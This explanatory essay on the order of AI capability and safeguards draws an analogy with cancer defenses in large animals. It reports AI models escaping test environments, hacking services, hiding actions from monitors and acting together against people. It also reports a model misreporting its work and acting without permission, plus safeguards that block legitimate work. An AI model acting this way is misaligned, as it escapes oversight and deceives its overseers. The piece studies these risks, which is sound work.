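Breeders can keep a cancer-prone breed going, but a wild lineage with the same problem may die out. Such losses affect genome studies as well as zoo records, and can make early defenses look more common than they were.

Suppose 100 lineages grew quickly, and only 20 of them already had good defenses. If 15 of those 20 survived but only eight of the other 80 did, 15 of the 23 survivors (65%) would have had their defenses first. A biologist studying the survivors would conclude that defenses usually come before growth, although in 80% of the lineages they did not. The lag between growth and better defenses would also look too short, because the lineages that went longest without better defenses would be the most likely to disappear.

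Cancer may more often limit a lineage's body size than drive the lineage extinct. If cancer kills enough of the largest animals in a population, smaller ones leave more offspring and body size stops increasing. Crespi and Summers (2005) include limits on the evolution of body form among the effects of selection against cancer. A lineage limited in this way may have living descendants, but their genomes would look like those of any other small or medium-sized animal.

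Biologists could reduce this bias by starting with lineages that gained extra tumor suppressors while small, instead of starting with giants. They would compare how often those lineages and similar ones without the copies later grew large. The comparison would include animals such as the tenrec, which gained copies and stayed small. It would still miss lineages that grew large and died out without leaving fossils. Even with fossils, DNA does not last long enough to show what defenses the oldest of these lineages had.

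## In what order have AI developers added capability and safeguards?

Biologists can only estimate when elephants' defenses appeared, often to within several million years. AI developers announce models and safeguards on specific dates, so the order of these announcements is much easier to follow. But the companies wrote most of this record themselves, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

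Scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. In reinforcement learning (RL), one stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Oversight covers the ways people find out what a model is doing and stop it if necessary, such as tests, monitoring and the power to pause its work. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require specified safeguards.

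OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that a model reaches the High threshold if it can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the Critical threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

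A developer can require a safeguard at three points:

- Before training, when the new capability doesn't yet exist.
- Before release, when the capability exists inside the company but the public can't use it.
- After an incident, when a model has already caused harm or escaped its limits.

Safeguards added before, at or after a model's release correspond roughly to defenses that evolve before, alongside or after growth. But a company's own staff may already be using a model before its release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, so a company can deploy a model internally without releasing it.

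### Early promises to put safeguards first

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Other developers made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes three early policies that all set conditions for halting development as well as release.

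OpenAI's first framework had one threshold for release and another for further training, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective training compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. A tenfold increase would have required at least three tests.

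Such tests detect a capability only after the model has acquired it. The developer can then stop training until its safeguards are ready, but the safeguards precede the capability only if the developer prepared them in advance. OpenAI moved toward preparing in advance when it began planning as though each new model could reach the High cyber threshold, without waiting for a test to show that one had.

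Anthropic moved the other way when version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the original promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception could apply much of the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

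### Safeguards added after the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face breach to an unreleased model. A rule that required developers to have safeguards in place only by the time of release could not have prevented that breach.

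OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented the incident, judging by tests OpenAI ran afterward. Such tests are easier to pass when the tester knows how the attack worked. But if the claim is right, OpenAI had built the safeguards it needed before the incident and was not using them in the research environment where it happened.

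OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a similar account of monitoring. The company had focused its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on its frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work gradually under stricter controls. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28.

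The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

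OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case from the same month. The company had tested a model trained to work on long tasks before a few staff began using it, but the model then failed in ways those tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

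Anthropic, which had also disclosed incidents during testing, took similar steps. On August 31, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

### A second escape and a second pause

OpenAI's repairs after July were incomplete. In August, it described new network controls meant to ensure that no single compromised system could give a model unauthorized internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

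This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems before it resumed training. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

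In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The September pause is over, but the evidence that its repairs were sufficient comes mainly from OpenAI.

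### GPT-6 Astra: safeguards before release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer adding safeguards alongside capability. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra met the threshold and judged the safeguards good enough for release. AFP reported that the release to selected customers began two days later.

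Capability and safeguards increased together over the summer as a whole, but capability came first during those few weeks. Astra probably already had the dangerous skills when OpenAI recognized that it might, and the company spent the next 25 days strengthening and testing its protections. These built on cyber safeguards that OpenAI had improved with each release since February, when it first treated a model as High.

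The evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used known ways around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past its refusals, although separate detectors might have caught some of those. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

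Another test recreated the conditions of the July incident. OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model may behave better if it recognizes a test.

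Better behavior in one model also did not carry over to the next. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, says the new model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra was, and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests and held the model back, so the release requirement worked here. But the model already existed, and OpenAI hoped to train later versions from the same base.

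### Moving the requirement back to training

While its September pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI proposes extending such arguments from deployment to the earlier stage of training.

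The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would also answer for safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

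The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only RL, not staff use or release. RL normally follows pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. A safety case at the RL stage would therefore come before the next gain in capability, but after the model had gained many of its abilities. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody anticipated.

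By November, OpenAI said it had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is well behaved. The company says frontier training should now take place without live internet access.

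Anthropic delayed an even earlier stage of development. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. The company had also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

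The table lists the main pauses and delays that the two companies reported in 2026.

| Developer | What it paused or delayed | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The July incident and early results on Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The same |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | A review of alignment and security |
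| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model's limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the clearest case of a developer putting safeguards before capability. The delay is voluntary and came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgment itself. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now brings about as much of that improvement as three months did then.

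AI development has sped up partly because AI models help build their successors. Anthropic has therefore begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models.

Hours after his announcement, OpenAI proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross a capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing.

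Developers can often predict roughly how perplexity will improve as they add computing power. That could give them time to prepare safeguards before training, whereas OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only by testing it. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity threshold.

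### When do legal requirements apply?

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to require safeguards. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company follows California's law and the EU's code of practice, applies mainly to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Amodei's proposed legislation would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. It would also let authorities block a release that posed unacceptable risks. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce its thresholds or what role governments would have.

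## Does the order found in evolution tell us how to sequence AI scaling and oversight?

AI developers and governments have to decide whether safeguards should be ready before a model becomes more capable, improve along with it, or follow later. Animal lineages that grew large went through something similar with their defenses against cancer. Several authors have compared cancer suppression with AI oversight, but they argue from how the defenses work, not from when they evolved. The idea that AI developers should follow the evolutionary order is therefore an untested analogy with serious weaknesses.

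### Cells and copies of a model

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a preprint about AI agents that copy themselves, makes the most detailed comparison between cancer and AI. The body controls which cells can divide and which can pass their traits to offspring, and cancer develops when a line of cells gets around those controls. Copies of an AI agent can inherit its weights, code and instructions. If some copies leave more successors than others, their traits become more common, even if no developer wanted them.

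Cadotte shows that controlling each escaped lineage isn't enough. In his simplest model,

U(t+1) = b × U(t) + c × H(t)

where H is the number of authorized copies and U the number of unauthorized ones in generation t. Each unauthorized copy leaves b unauthorized successors on average, and each authorized copy produces c unauthorized ones.

Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 authorized copies, and their number doubles every generation. One in 100 produces an unauthorized copy (c = 0.01). Monitoring removes these so quickly that each leaves only half a successor on average (b = 0.5). The number of unauthorized copies is then:

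- 10 after one generation
- 25 after two
- about 6,800 after ten.

Each unauthorized lineage dies out, but the growing authorized population keeps starting new ones. The developer would have to halve the escape rate every time the authorized population doubled to keep the number of unauthorized copies steady. Peto's paradox involves the same arithmetic, because an animal with twice as many cells needs each cell to be about half as likely to turn malignant to keep its cancer risk the same. In both cases, a defense that was good enough before may become inadequate as the population grows.

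Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* describes the genes that trigger DNA repair as "the cooperation police." The LessWrong forum post *Cancer as a multi agent alignment failure* treats cancer cells as agents that pursue their own survival at the body's expense. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) argues that current robots and computers can't get anything like cancer, because their parts are passive and have no significant agendas of their own. That argument is reasonable for a single model on ordinary hardware, but weaker for a large group of agents that can each act.

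Groups of AI agents can also fail in a way that cancer doesn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Cancer begins when cells stop cooperating with the body, but these agents cooperated with one another against everyone else. Controls modeled on tumor suppressors, which stop or kill individual cells that go wrong, might not have helped.

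### Differences that affect the order

Natural selection has no foresight, so the order in which defenses evolved shows what selection could produce, not what works best. Cadotte points out that developers can specify in advance who may copy a model, what its successors inherit and which resources they can use. Developers can also test these controls before deployment, but the results may not hold for later models. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this problem to studying human medicine by experimenting only on lab mice.

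Cancer usually dies with the animal it kills. *Cancer as a Form of Runaway Polarization* notes that transmissible cancers are extremely rare in humans. A species can therefore lose 2% of its animals to cancer for thousands of generations while a better defense spreads. AI agents, however, can copy themselves to other computers. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines. That is only a prediction, but if failures can spread even a fraction as far, developers can't safely wait for repeated failures to improve their oversight.

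Mutations occur largely independently in different cells, but copies of a model share the same faults, so layers of defense built from one model can all fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks will get past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, 10% will still get through, however many copies are added. The closest equivalent in humans is an inherited fault in *TP53*, which every cell carries and which makes cancer very likely.

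*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws a related lesson from the immune system, which relies on many kinds of cells and antibodies, but it cautions that analogies between such different fields have inherent limits. One advantage of shared weights is that a developer can repair every copy it controls at once, while a useful mutation takes thousands of generations to spread.

Defenses against cancer also had a long time to evolve. By rough estimates, a useful gene copy could appear and spread among elephants' ancestors in about a twentieth of the time their body mass took to double. Developers can build safeguards far faster than natural selection can, but AI models also improve far faster than elephants evolved larger bodies, so we can't infer from biology whether safeguards or capabilities develop faster in AI.

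Surviving animals are also a biased sample, since lineages that grew too large for their cancer defenses and died out left no genomes. AI developers can study failures directly from logs and incident reports, if companies keep and share them.

### Does oversight keep up with capability?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen or narrow the gap. Experiments on AI models that oversee other models are more relevant here than evidence from the elephant genome.

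In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. In a game that favors neither side, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one.

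| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from greater general ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseer |

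A judge in Debate who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Oversight did poorly in all four games when the overseer was much weaker, and the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

The last column is more encouraging because in three of the games, greater general ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. If developers improved both equally, oversight in those games would get easier. In Backdoor Code it would get harder because the stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

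These games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive, and instructed deception may differ from deception that a model develops in training. The models are at least a year and a half old, so the percentages don't measure how well developers can oversee current systems. The more useful result is that success depends on the size of the gap and on the task.

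People may also lose track of AI systems because they produce too much work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code grew while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are only a rough sign of how well people understand code, and companies may review theirs differently. But scalable oversight protocols are designed for supervising AI that outperforms people, and Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading developer using them in production.

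They propose that independent auditors choose important pieces of research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If the staff can't, the work and any release that depends on it stop until they can. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. Such audits would force oversight to improve *alongside* capability, because research would have to wait whenever the staff's understanding fell behind.

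### Safeguards before each increase

Two proposals follow this order. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed thresholds that developers would not pass until they could adequately understand and monitor their models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a risk assessment before every training run.

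The best reason for this order is that a model can do harm as soon as it has a dangerous capability, even inside the company. Some failures may also be permanent. Engels and colleagues calculate how the chance of keeping control shrinks as developers repeat the same risk. If the risk of losing control is 10% each time, the chance of keeping it falls below half after seven rounds.

The Afrotherian data seem to support putting safeguards first only in part. The elephants' ancestors had many extra tumor suppressors long before their descendants weighed several tons. But the strongest burst of duplications came on a branch where the animals were also growing, and the *TP53* retrogene with the best evidence of working probably became active only once the animals were already large.

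Sloths and armadillos are a better example of early duplication, but even they don't show that a lineage needs its defenses before it grows large. We would have to know what happened to similar lineages that grew without those defenses.

The biological support for putting safeguards first is therefore weak, but the case for it rests mainly on how AI differs from animals. AI failures can spread, copies share faults, and developers can prepare for a capability that doesn't exist yet.

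The main objection is that it's hard to design or test a safeguard for something no model can do yet. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### Small increases, with lessons from use

Developers could instead make a model slightly more capable, learn from how it behaves in use, and improve the safeguards before the next increase. Some failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks, for example, appeared only after staff began using it. Part of the argument for this approach comes from Amodei, who describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, though he uses the point to argue for slowing down, not for releasing models to learn from them.

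The theory of nested oversight also favors small steps, but only under certain conditions. Suppose developers want to oversee a model rated 1,000 points above their trusted overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Engels and colleagues' formula then gives these chances of success:

| Overseer's advantage over an equally capable opponent | One step of 1,000 points | Five steps of 200 points |
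|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 24% | 86% |
| None | 0.3% | 0.08% |

With the 800-point advantage, each small step succeeds 97% of the time, so all five usually succeed. With no advantage, each succeeds only 24% of the time, and the overseer would do slightly better with a single large step. The formula also assumes that developers can trust each model before it oversees the next one. It therefore supports careful checks between small increases more than learning from mistakes after release.

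Evolution seems to support small steps as well, since animals can alternate between growing larger and gaining better defenses, as they may have done on the Tethytherian stem. But selection improves defenses only because animals without them die or leave fewer offspring. The comparison might hold for AI failures that are minor, easy to notice and limited to one customer, but it doesn't hold for failures that spread or that nobody can undo.

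Developers may also learn the wrong lessons from how people use a model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less skeptical. Training a model on users' ratings could then make it harder to oversee. Natural selection has a similar weakness, since it acts only weakly on cancers that develop after reproduction.

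### A slower pace for every developer

Amodei's September essay proposes that companies slow down together. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide.

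Competition is the reason to act jointly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models become critically dangerous, could greatly reduce the risk.

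Large dog breeds, which may have outgrown their cancer defenses, seem to support him, but the evidence for that lag is tentative. Mutation and selection can also keep improving a lineage's defenses while it stays the same size, whereas a pause in AI development helps only if people use it to build better safeguards. Evolution also offers no example of joint pacing, since competing lineages can't agree to grow slowly.

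The link that Butler and colleagues found in birds and mammals doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either, that fast growth produces safety. Their measure counts shrinkage as well as growth, a reanalysis found no link, and the zoo animals all descend from lineages that survived. Even rapid evolutionary growth is slow by human standards. At 25 years per generation, the elephants' ancestors had at least 200,000 generations for each doubling of mass. The correlation can't show how much cancer the animals had while their lineages were growing larger, and it gives no reason to think that safeguards will appear because AI development is fast.

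Amodei's critics disagree about who should control the pace and how much slower it should be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address failures inside the companies.

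In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says Amodei's plans don't go far enough. He expects making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US negotiates an international agreement. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

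Whether the US could slow down alone depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the US could probably slow down without losing its lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. A lead of about a year might allow a modest slowdown, but not the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, unless China slowed down too.
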